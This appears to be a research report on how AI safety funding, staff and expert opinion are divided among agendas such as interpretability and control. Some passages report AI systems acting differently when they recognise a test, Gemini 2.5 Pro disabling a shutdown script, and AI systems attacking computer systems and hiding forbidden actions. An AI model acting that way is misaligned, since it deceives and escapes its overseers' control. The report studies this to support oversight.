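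The interpretability figure is far too low. A single award described in Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, for research, course materials and mentoring, was worth $737,000, or 71% of the supposed total. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) describes smaller awards from 2023, including $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside networks during training, and $2,500 for Neuronpedia.

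Much more interpretability money comes through grants with broader names. The MATS fellowship counts as field-building, the largest category in the count at $326 million. If 25 to 31 of its fellows worked on interpretability in a recent round, at $5,000 a month for three months, their stipends alone came to between $375,000 and $465,000. Grants to whole organisations are just as hard to divide by research agenda. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces a description of a $28.7 million grant for research staff, a fellowship and a governance team, which doesn't give the amount for each.

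Larger databases don't yet solve the problem. Manifund's Trace database now tracks $3.5 billion in more than 4,900 grants and lets users sort them by area (*Announcing Trace*). Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the area tags and that some may be wrong. Trace also fills gaps with estimates. It lists individual grants for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's money.

Someone could get a better breakdown by asking the recipients of the 50 largest grants how many staff worked on each agenda. That would cover most of the spending, because the money is concentrated in the largest grants.

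### Public money

Governments pay for some safety research directly. The largest international programme with published results is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when UK AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Some of this is private money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and other companies and foundations are also backers.

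The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of the total. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists 11 research areas, from cryptography and economic theory to interpretability and benchmark design. None of the three projects the institute highlighted is a typical interpretability project. They concern an AI system designed to have no goals of its own, the economics of incentives, and a more predictable way of training networks.

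This was partly deliberate, as UK AISI said it had focused on areas it thought safety researchers underrated. In the earlier model's terms, the institute was trying to put a premium on agenda B. Interpretability was still eligible, and The Alignment Project described it as a way to detect hidden properties such as deception.

The government had practical reasons for funding the project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* quotes the government's view that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", and the technology secretary's promise to protect the public from serious risks. The institute chose the research areas and invited applications months before the breakthrough label appeared, so the label cannot explain either decision, though the winners were named a month after it.

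Public funding can also stop suddenly. UK AISI first said it would open another round in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year.

AI Forge, a programme of the US federal research agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation, has four named topics: interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. It could therefore increase funding for several agendas at once. Its second cycle offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work, with first proposals due on 6 November 2026.

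### Venture investment

Interpretability has received far more money from investors than from recorded grants. Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. That is 48 times the total interpretability grants recorded in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*. The paper also lists four other investments in safety start-ups, worth $218.5 million together, but those companies mainly sell protection against attacks on AI systems.

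Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion on 5 February 2026, 24 days after the label. This is the largest known sum raised for interpretability since the label. Investors usually need longer than that to agree a round of this size, so talks had probably started before the list came out. There is no public evidence that investors used the label to reassure their partners or justify a higher price, though they could have.

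Investors also differ from foundations in expecting a financial return, which in Goodfire's case depends on customers buying its tools for understanding and adjusting AI models. A customer might use them to make a medical model more accurate, which need not make AI safer. The $200 million from these two rounds shows that investors see commercial promise in interpretability, but only part of that money is comparable to a safety grant.

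Grants and investments are also becoming harder to distinguish. Coefficient now invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. It normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the companies its policy grants might affect.

### Large awards before and after January 2026

The following table puts the main awards in order.

| Award | Date | Amount | Main work | Stated aim or reason |
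|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's call | Early 2025 | about $40 million | 21 technical areas | Powerful AI may pursue goals nobody gave it |
| Goodfire | April 2025 | $50 million | Interpretability | Commercial return |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | 11 areas | Public safety and wider use of AI |
| FAR.AI | September 2025 | $28.7 million | Several agendas | Expanding its research and training |
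| MIT Technology Review's list | 12 January 2026 | – | Interpretability | – |
| Goodfire | February 2026 | $150 million | Interpretability | Commercial return |
| Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million | Theory and experiments | Scaling up rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Reported September 2026 | over $70 million | Control | Its record of starting important agendas |
| Epoch AI | Reported September 2026 | $68 million | Data on AI progress, benchmarks | Reliable public information |

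FAR.AI published *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) two days after the magazine's list came out, but its funders had committed the money in 2025. A study that dated this grant by the press release would wrongly count it as funding committed after the list.

The grant to Resolution, a new nonprofit, is easier to interpret. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported it on 10 July, and Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and the decision. Coefficient therefore discussed and approved its largest AI safety grant entirely after the label, and it chose work that centres on theory. Of the $160 million, $108 million is firm and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs.

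Even this grant is hard to assign to one agenda. Resolution brought together researchers from the UK institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, so some of the money may fund work that began as interpretability.

Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building in 2026, and committed $352 million in August. It attributes this growth to rapid progress in AI, the chance that transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the need to prepare the field for possible new donors. It does not mention press coverage. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to help governments test AI models, because regulators had the authority to test models but lacked the resources to do so.

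Foundations' stated reasons for their grants are weak evidence, since hardly any foundation would admit that a magazine had influenced it. Where the money went is better evidence. The largest philanthropic awards since January have gone to theory, control and public data on AI, which suggests that the label did not strongly influence the main funder. Interpretability's share may have fallen even if its funding grew, because the total roughly tripled.

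A smaller effect could still emerge, since several relevant results are missing. Schmidt Sciences closed a call specifically for interpretability on 26 May 2026 and was due to announce the results that summer, but by 1 November it had named no winners and published no total. Lightcone Commons had not published the results of its first round either. Even if Schmidt published a complete list, showing an effect would require comparing it with Schmidt's earlier spending on interpretability and finding out when its staff decided to hold the call.

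New donors are probably the most open to influence, and they may only now be arriving. Resolution expects large new gifts from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

### Prize contests

Contest organisers, unlike the magazine's editors, can choose a problem before it is popular, and alignment organisations have used contests mainly for neglected problems.

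The Alignment Research Center ran a prize contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that matched the footage, it may still answer that the diamond is safe. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest answer, and the organisers looked for cases in which it would fail.

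The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for its Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. That is a cheap way to get many people to think about a hard problem, though a proposal may represent only a few days' work and none solved the problem.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later in 2022, offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task told the model to redefine π as 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to ignore the instruction and answer 3. The judges awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000, or $55,000 in total, and no first or second prizes. The contest produced a useful collection of tests, but when researchers at Google then tested a larger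 model, performance recovered on six of the eleven tasks.

More recent prizes have also mostly been for work outside interpretability. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. In its first round in 2026, it gave $132,000 in grants to eight of more than 100 applicants. It has also paid $75,000 in prizes for completed research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of between $5 million and $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies to catch security risks before the companies release new models. Only organisations with access to those companies could realistically win it.

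Schmidt Sciences is running an interpretability competition between "red" and "blue" teams, in partnership with David Bau of Northeastern University and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that gives researchers access to the internals of large models. The competition has no public application route, so it is unlikely to bring in many newcomers.

Brunt and colleagues found that farming prizes attracted many more competitors, and the 197 proposals suggest that alignment prizes can too. But a list of winners does not show whether anyone kept working on the problem. To find out, the organisers would have to compare what winners and entrants who narrowly missed a prize were working on a few years later.

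Staying in the field also takes money, and a $5,000 prize pays for a few weeks at most. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 95 grants, averaging about $59,000, to people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. Its 1,181 rapid grants averaged just under $3,000. Contest organisers who want entrants to change careers would probably do better to offer the best of them a year's salary than to increase the prizes.

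### Interpretability inside AI companies

Most of the results in the magazine's entry came from Anthropic, which pays its researchers from its own funds. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do the same, and Arb Research lists interpretability among OpenAI's safety teams. These companies do not publish what they spend on each agenda. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* gives DeepMind's declared spending in 2024 as £1.3 billion, but that covers the whole company and leaves out most of its computing costs.

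If AI companies together employed only 50 interpretability researchers, at $500,000 a year each in pay and computing, they would spend $25 million a year. That is about 24 times the $1.04 million in grants that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records in total since 2005.

This also largely explains why, in the count, interpretability receives about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants would predict. The calculation compares papers with grant money, so it includes papers by company researchers but not their salaries. Adding the hypothetical $25 million would reduce the factor from 37 to about 1.5. The real correction would be different, because companies also pay for evaluations, control and oversight, but the published factor is not good evidence that interpretability lacks money.

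Foundations may give less to interpretability because companies already pay for it. Grant-makers who want to add something new have reason to prefer theory or independent testing, which companies have less commercial incentive to fund. Low grant totals for interpretability can therefore reflect a sensible division of labour. Grant databases also would not record the change if the breakthrough label persuaded a company to enlarge its interpretability team.

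## Hiring, headcounts and changes of direction in research teams

Grant records omit company-funded research. Headcounts could capture some of it, and could show whether the applications and grants of 2026 led to jobs. But the existing counts are rough, and the best one predates the breakthrough label.

### How many people work on each agenda

The most detailed public count, from September 2025, lists 70 technical AI safety organisations and estimates the number of full-time equivalent staff (FTEs) at each. The totals were about 600 FTEs in technical research, twice the same compiler's estimate for 2022, and about 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work.

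The compiler used an AI search tool to find organisations, then looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The final figure for each organisation was an intuitive guess. The table adds up the entries for organisations that were still active.

| Category | Organisations | FTEs | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical safety | 15 | 170 to 200 | Google DeepMind, MATS, Stanford |
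| Interpretability | 10 | 122 | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29, Transluce 15 |
| Evaluations | 3 | 100 | UK AISI 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| General safety of language models | 14 | 82 | OpenAI 15 |
| Theory | 4 | 12 | Dovetail Research 5 |
| Control | 2 | 11 | Redwood Research 10 |
| Everything else | 18 | 87 | David Krueger's group 15 |

The miscellaneous total is a range because one organisation appears twice with different figures. By this count, about a fifth of technical safety staff worked on interpretability, eleven times as many as worked on control.

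The ratio is unreliable because the compiler put each organisation in a single category. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 13 safety teams at the company, only one of which is called Interpretability. The compiler counted Google DeepMind's interpretability team in the miscellaneous group. Redwood accounts for nearly all of the control staff, although the review also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and UK AISI as working on control.

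The count also misses many people. It covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it leaves out university researchers who do similar work under another name, and it includes few Chinese groups. It listed 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the group put the number at about 18. Another reader noticed that the compiler kept revising the totals for past years upwards and suggested that the true total might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 people.

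Estimates for single agendas are even less precise. The *Shallow review* gives 10 to 100 FTEs for chain-of-thought monitoring and 5 to 50 for control, so control could have grown tenfold without leaving its range. The review also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, so a company could double its interpretability team and barely change its total headcount.

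No comparable count for 2026 appears to be public. Repeating the 2025 method would give a total for 2026 but would measure growth poorly, because the compiler assumed that each organisation had always had its current number of staff. Google DeepMind, for example, is listed with 30 safety researchers in every year since 2010. To make an update useful, the compiler could ask each organisation how many people worked on each research agenda in December 2025 and in December 2026.

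But interpretability had clearly grown before it received the label. Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for 80,000 Hours before the magazine's list came out, described "enormous hype" and growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. His "hundreds" is compatible with the count of 122 FTEs if he included students and academics whom that count leaves out.

### Why more applicants need not mean more jobs

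In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Employers had plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors before the quality of the work suffers, even if there is money to hire more. Employers therefore preferred people who could choose their own research questions and work with little help.

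If 40 senior interpretability researchers can each supervise three juniors, they can take on 120, however many apply. That number grows only when some juniors learn to supervise others, which takes years, or when senior people arrive from elsewhere. Physicists and engineers joined neural network research in large numbers in the 1980s, so a label could in principle attract established scientists who are ready to lead a group. Myers's results on biomedical research suggest that few would move far from their current topics.

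Many juniors are already looking for work. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical AI safety fellowships in 2026, about four times the 600 FTEs in the September 2025 count. Some will have completed more than one fellowship, and others will return to a degree or another job, but the field at its present size cannot hire most of the rest.

Employers also put little weight on the kind of signal a magazine provides. They relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague, and considered both more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student who chose a topic for its prestige would therefore gain less from it when applying for jobs than they might expect.

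Fellowships matter because they let employers see people work. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. Many would probably have found safety jobs anyway, since MATS accepts only a small share of applicants. At Anthropic, fellows can work directly with the people who might later hire them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a project in which a fellow and the company's interpretability team improved a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Neither programme appears to publish hiring rates by research agenda, so it is unclear whether fellows working on interpretability find jobs more easily than those working on AI control.

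The skills newcomers learn from a popular agenda may also lose value. According to MATS Research, technical employers at the time mostly wanted "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments within an established line of research. A well-known agenda with good tutorials is an obvious place to train for that. But most of the technical organisations expected to place more value within two years on "Connectors", who create new lines of research, because AI would do more of the routine experiments. Senior engineers were already getting more out of AI coding tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing.

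These interviews were not a quantitative survey. MATS chose the organisations, and it stands to benefit from the conclusion that fellowships are a good way to find staff. It also did not separate the answers by research agenda. The shortage of supervisors could be worse in control than in interpretability, because control has fewer experienced researchers. If so, moving junior researchers from interpretability to control would not help much until control had more people to supervise them.

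### Why Google DeepMind's team changed direction

On 1 December 2025, six weeks before the magazine published its list, Nanda's team announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team had turned over the previous year to safety problems on which it could measure progress. The team cited both technical setbacks and new opportunities as reasons.

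The main setback was with sparse autoencoders, the method described in Heaven's feature. The team spent much of 2024 on them, hoping to translate any pattern of activity inside a model into recognisable concepts. It measured progress by how closely the autoencoders' simplified copy of the activity matched the original. The copies improved but never became exact, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

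Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a detector built from a sparse autoencoder's concepts would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary detector, but it mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from a model. The team concluded that they were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, but not enough to justify the field's effort on them.

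Other obstacles affected reverse engineering as a whole. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so individual neurons may respond to several unrelated things. When researchers switch off one component to see what it does, other components may compensate and hide the effect. AI agents are even harder to reverse engineer because their behaviour depends on long chains of reasoning, random choices between words, and the results from outside tools.

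Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that made interpretability useful even when it explained them only partly. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. A team led by Jack Lindsey compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction as the model ran, it misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Concepts from sparse autoencoders worked no better than this simple subtraction.

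In another case, Nanda's team needed no internal measurements to investigate why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like resistance to human control. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied.

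Under the new approach, researchers start with the simplest method and add complexity only when that fails. They pick a measurable task, such as finding a hidden aim that colleagues have trained into a model, to stand in for a larger goal. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is working.

The team kept much of its older work after the change. It still examines and alters models' internal activity, and it still supports research on new methods when existing ones fall short. Google DeepMind called complete reverse engineering one bet among several and did not ask everyone to abandon it. It claimed that the next interpretability researcher would probably achieve more by working on practical safety tasks. This is a judgement about the marginal value of two kinds of work within one agenda.

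### Anthropic's change a year later

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced most of the results in the magazine's entry, had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift took place over the previous year, so it was under way while the label was new.

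Part of the reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. The team also had more urgent work. Anthropic can often catch misbehaviour by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but that will become less reliable if models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

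Demand also grew because Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know why a model had acted as it did, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability researchers. The team has put significant effort into these investigations and into explaining the results publicly.

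One method made the practical work easier. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of language models to put a third model's internal activity into words:

1. The first model receives a list of numbers that records the activity at one point in the third model, and writes a short description of it.
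2. The second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
3. Training rewards both models for an accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity.

This training does not directly reward the first model for writing a readable or truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, they used the technique to find cases in which the model had apparently recognised a test without mentioning it. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

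Anthropic's team kept a programme of basic science on how models think and how training in one situation affects behaviour in others. Work on general tools also continues, including the fellow's project published in October. The team changed its priorities and how soon it expects results, but it didn't leave interpretability.

### Did these teams follow research results or recognition?

The Google DeepMind announcement came before the label, so the label cannot have prompted it. Anthropic's change did overlap with the label, but a team that wanted to benefit from the magazine's praise would have expanded its attempts to map whole models. Both teams instead gave less priority to the kind of work that had made interpretability famous.

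The teams' stated reasons are also fairly credible, because researchers have little to gain from admitting "significant tactical errors", as the Google DeepMind team did about its work on sparse autoencoders. Companies do have commercial reasons to prefer monitors they can use now over explanations that may take decades, but even if those reasons drove the change, the press had no obvious role in it. Recognition could have protected the teams' budgets while their work changed, but this is hard to check because neither company publishes the size of its team over time.

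In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that interpretability researchers misread their early evidence. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, seemed to make sense, so researchers concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts together. Cammarata attributes the problem mostly to that network's design and to weak tools. With later design improvements and the same network size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds for the largest language models, researchers could study their neurons directly, and the original goal would look more achievable.

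The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Buying a start-up is one way to hire an experienced team when senior researchers are scarce. Altman's interest in that work again suggests that leading companies respond more to research than to a magazine's list, though Goodfire's large investment rounds had also made it prominent.

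Recognition may matter more outside these companies. Much of the wider field was still working on the methods that Google DeepMind had given less priority. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* counts 44 papers from 2025 on sparse autoencoders and related methods and 33 on reverse engineering, but only 3 under "pragmatic interpretability". The contrast is partly due to classification. Including papers on steering models, monitoring concepts and detecting lies, which are similar in spirit, raises the 3 to 40. Even then, the older methods had almost twice as many papers.

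That gap could exist even if fame had no effect. A paper published in 2025 may come from a project begun in 2023, and a doctoral student cannot easily drop a half-finished thesis when a company changes direction. Good public tools also keep a method in use. But the delay creates a risk for people who enter the field because of a breakthrough label. Someone who read about sparse autoencoders in January 2026 and began a PhD on them that autumn would have started about a year and a half after Google DeepMind's team first published its doubts, in March 2025.

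Beginners' training material could have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's team does not consider very small language models such as GPT-2 promising for finding results that will hold for the most capable systems, and it holds projects on them to a higher standard. Many newcomers learn on GPT-2, which is fine as practice but becomes a problem if they build a research project around a small model because it is the only one they know.

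Mentors can correct for this delay. Several of the projects the Google DeepMind team used to illustrate its approach came from MATS fellows it had supervised, including one on how reasoning models differ from their base models. Fellows who join such a project learn what an experienced team now considers useful before they commit to a topic. The team also argues that simple methods suit researchers outside AI companies because these methods need less computing power. People who work alone or in a university department with no safety specialists hear less of this advice and have more reason to rely on public reputation. There are no public data on how many of them took up interpretability in 2026.

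The changes of direction also affect how much harm an influx of newcomers would do. If a label draws someone from control to interpretability, and their new team assigns them to build monitors that catch misbehaving models, the field may lose little, because control researchers need that work. The 2025 headcount would still show one fewer person in control, because it classifies people by their employer's agenda rather than their current task.

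### The missing data on job postings

No public dataset appears to count AI safety job postings by research agenda. The closest evidence is a recent analysis of the 80,000 Hours job board, in which nearly half of the positions at AI companies required information security skills. Skill requirements don't reliably show which agenda a job belongs to, since an interpretability team and a control team might both want the same skill.

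A researcher could build the missing series from archived copies of the board. They would have to classify jobs by their duties, because titles can stay the same while the work changes, as it did at Anthropic. The series would also need to start at least a year before January 2026, since interpretability teams were already growing then.

Even a careful count of postings would miss many jobs. Employers told MATS Research that they prefer people they have already worked with, so a fellow may get an offer without competing for an advertised post. When AI companies need people to turn safety research into working products, they also often use engineers they already employ. As interpretability tools move into production, more of the new work may go to those engineers, so the number of advertised interpretability jobs could stay flat while more people do the work.

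## What experts say about the balance between agendas

The balance between agendas is distorted only if the next researcher or dollar would achieve more elsewhere. Headcounts, grants and fellowship places show where people and money have gone, but they can't show this, so the best available evidence is the judgement of people who know the work. Most of the published judgements date from before January 2026, too early for the breakthrough label to have influenced them.

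### A ranking of 105 research areas

The most detailed ranking comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate them, mostly authors of important papers in each area, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them on two five-point scales:

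- **Importance:** whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The team multiplied the two averages, for a maximum possible score of 25, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each scale. The top area, with 21.25, was forecasting which abilities new models will gain as they grow. The table lists some of the other ranks alongside the September 2025 headcount.

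| Research agenda | Areas in the survey, with rank out of 76 | Staff (FTEs) |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Weapons of mass destruction 2; deception and related behaviour 3; cyberattacks 5; methods and metrics 14 | 100 |
| Control | Monitoring AI agents 4; safeguards for untrusted models 15 | 11 |
| Multi-agent risk | Metrics 7; security 8; safety of interactions 11 | No separate figure |
| Interpretability | Testing and applying methods 13; foundations 55; features and circuits 60 | 122 |
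| Scalable oversight | Debate 32 | No separate figure |
| Theory | Decision theory 53; embedded agency 59 | 12 |

The survey's areas only roughly match the headcount's categories, but comparing them shows that an area's size says little about whether it has enough people or money. Evaluations had nearly as many staff as interpretability, yet O'Brien and colleagues concluded that tests of dangerous capabilities were still underfunded relative to their importance. Control had about a tenth as many people and also ranked high. Theory was about as small as control but ranked low, so it may have been about the right size.

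Respondents largely agreed that testing and applying interpretability methods was promising, but they disagreed more about features and circuits, the work that made the field famous, than about almost any other area. Seven people rated the importance of this work, and the published average and variance fit only two possible sets of ratings. In both, four or five people agreed that it was important and two or three disagreed, so its low rank reflects a split rather than a shared low opinion.

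The survey's clearest hint of a distortion is therefore within interpretability, in the balance between mapping circuits and applying methods. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved their teams in the direction these ratings favoured.

The scores are fragile. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and it would have come sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. A five-point scale also can't show that one problem matters ten times as much as another. The tractability question comes close to measuring marginal value because it is about extra money, but the importance question is about solving the whole problem. Work that takes more than two years to pay off was bound to score badly.

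O'Brien and colleagues also warned that newcomers and funders might follow the most visible laboratories and crowd out more useful but less publicized work, though their survey did not test this. One remedy they proposed was for governments to announce which research gaps matter most. This would give agenda B a recognition premium, as in the earlier model.

### What alignment researchers think of the field

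In early 2024, the technology company AE Studio ran its *Survey for alignment researchers*, which took 10 to 15 minutes, and offered to donate $40 to a safety organisation for each completed form. About 125 researchers took part, according to Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that these researchers predicted very accurately how promising their colleagues would consider each research direction, and that they doubted the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio took this as support for pursuing neglected approaches, but the support is weak because a field that is behind schedule might do better to put more people on its best existing agenda. AE Studio also has a stake in the conclusion. Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* lists the company and two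 of the survey's organisers among those working on neglected approaches.

The accurate predictions show that researchers know the common opinion, which can still be wrong. They may also mean the opinions aren't very independent, in which case the 125 answers contain much less information than 125 independent ones would.

No comparable ranking from 2026 appears to be public. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from 2025, lists priorities identified by scientists from several regions but does not rank them. Its 2026 successor describes three priorities as critical but includes no ratings for each agenda.

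### Objections to the science

Some critics of interpretability's share of AI safety talent and funding say the science won't deliver what people hope for, while others say it gets more attention than its results deserve. These claims are easy to confuse, but the first would matter even if the field got no press coverage.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had taught at AI safety bootcamps, made both points in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had listed 20 ways interpretability might reduce the risk from AI, and Segerie disagreed with most of them, usually because he thought another method was likely to work better.

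Segerie mainly criticised the hope of catching a deceptive model by examining its parts. If researchers find a component that responds to pictures of guns, the model might be dangerous, or it might just be good at recognising guns. Segerie compared this to judging a substance by its individual atoms. A model could also deceive people through a combination of harmless parts, so a complete list of its parts would not be enough to declare it safe.

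Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott criticized the goal of fully explaining AI models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. An explanation that short has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott compared neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule.

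They also listed methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. A 2020 study found that the maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence. When researchers tried a different set of texts in 2021, the pattern vanished.
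- In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components that a large model called Chinchilla used for one task. A slight change in the task's format made the explanation less accurate.

These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will fully explain a large model soon, but weaker reasons to doubt partial explanations. Investigators who want to know whether a model recognised a test don't need a summary of the whole model, so they don't have to fit terabytes into a paragraph.

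Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative, which also involves looking inside models. Researchers study patterns of activity across many neurons, then strengthen or suppress them to change the model's behaviour. Hendrycks has worked on this method, so the article partly argues for a rival approach. Surveys of the field usually count such work as interpretability, so a reader who fully accepted the article's argument might change methods but still work on interpretability.

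Their view that returns so far are "roughly nonexistent" also describes past work as a whole, but whether the balance between agendas is distorted depends on what the next researcher would add to each. Ten poor years could mean that the problem is hopeless, or that researchers have only just built the tools they need. The article's argument about complex systems supports the first reading, but the article does not compare another year of interpretability with another year of control or evaluations.

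### Objections to the attention it gets

Segerie's evidence that interpretability was popular came mostly from training programmes. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie admitted steering too many students towards the topic, but was less sure that too many senior researchers worked on it.

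In the replies to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, the person who ran that ARENA course objected that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork. Participants had spent a lot of time around interpretability researchers, and the topic suited a short project. Choosing interpretability for a final project is therefore weak evidence that someone will make a career of it.

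Both critiques also complain of hype. Segerie thought the field judged interpretability results more generously than other safety research. For example, researchers had found prompts that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots without looking inside the models. Segerie suspected that the same result from an interpretability team would have caused far more excitement. Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that attention should depend on the track record and not mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Neither critique offers evidence that publicity changed anyone's choice of topic. If company leaders and grantmakers were responsible for the excess, the enthusiasm already existed when the magazine's editors joined in.

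Commenters on *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* suggested other reasons for interpretability's popularity. One pointed to its quick feedback and called many other alignment directions "utterly soul grinding". Another was confident that some young researchers choose it because it trains them for well-paid engineering jobs. If so, less press coverage would do little to reduce its appeal. Several commenters still thought the field was searching where it is easiest to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

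Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained in 2025 that interpretability sometimes met "substantial cultural resistance" in universities, and was concerned by reports that a major conference had rejected a popular workshop on the subject. A breakthrough label from a general technology magazine might have helped academics facing such resistance more than it helped researchers at Anthropic.

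### The case for more interpretability

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei argued that understanding of AI was in a race with its growing power. Asking a model whether it is deceptive is unreliable because a deceptive model would lie. Amodei therefore wanted other companies, academics and especially neuroscientists to put more effort into studying how models work internally.

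Amodei's timelines pose a problem for the urgency argument. He thought AI systems equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years. The midpoint of that range is late 2032. Even on the optimistic assumption that doubling the number of researchers would halve the time, the MRI would not arrive until early 2029. The shorter the time available, the stronger the case for methods that produce results soon, whichever agenda they belong to.

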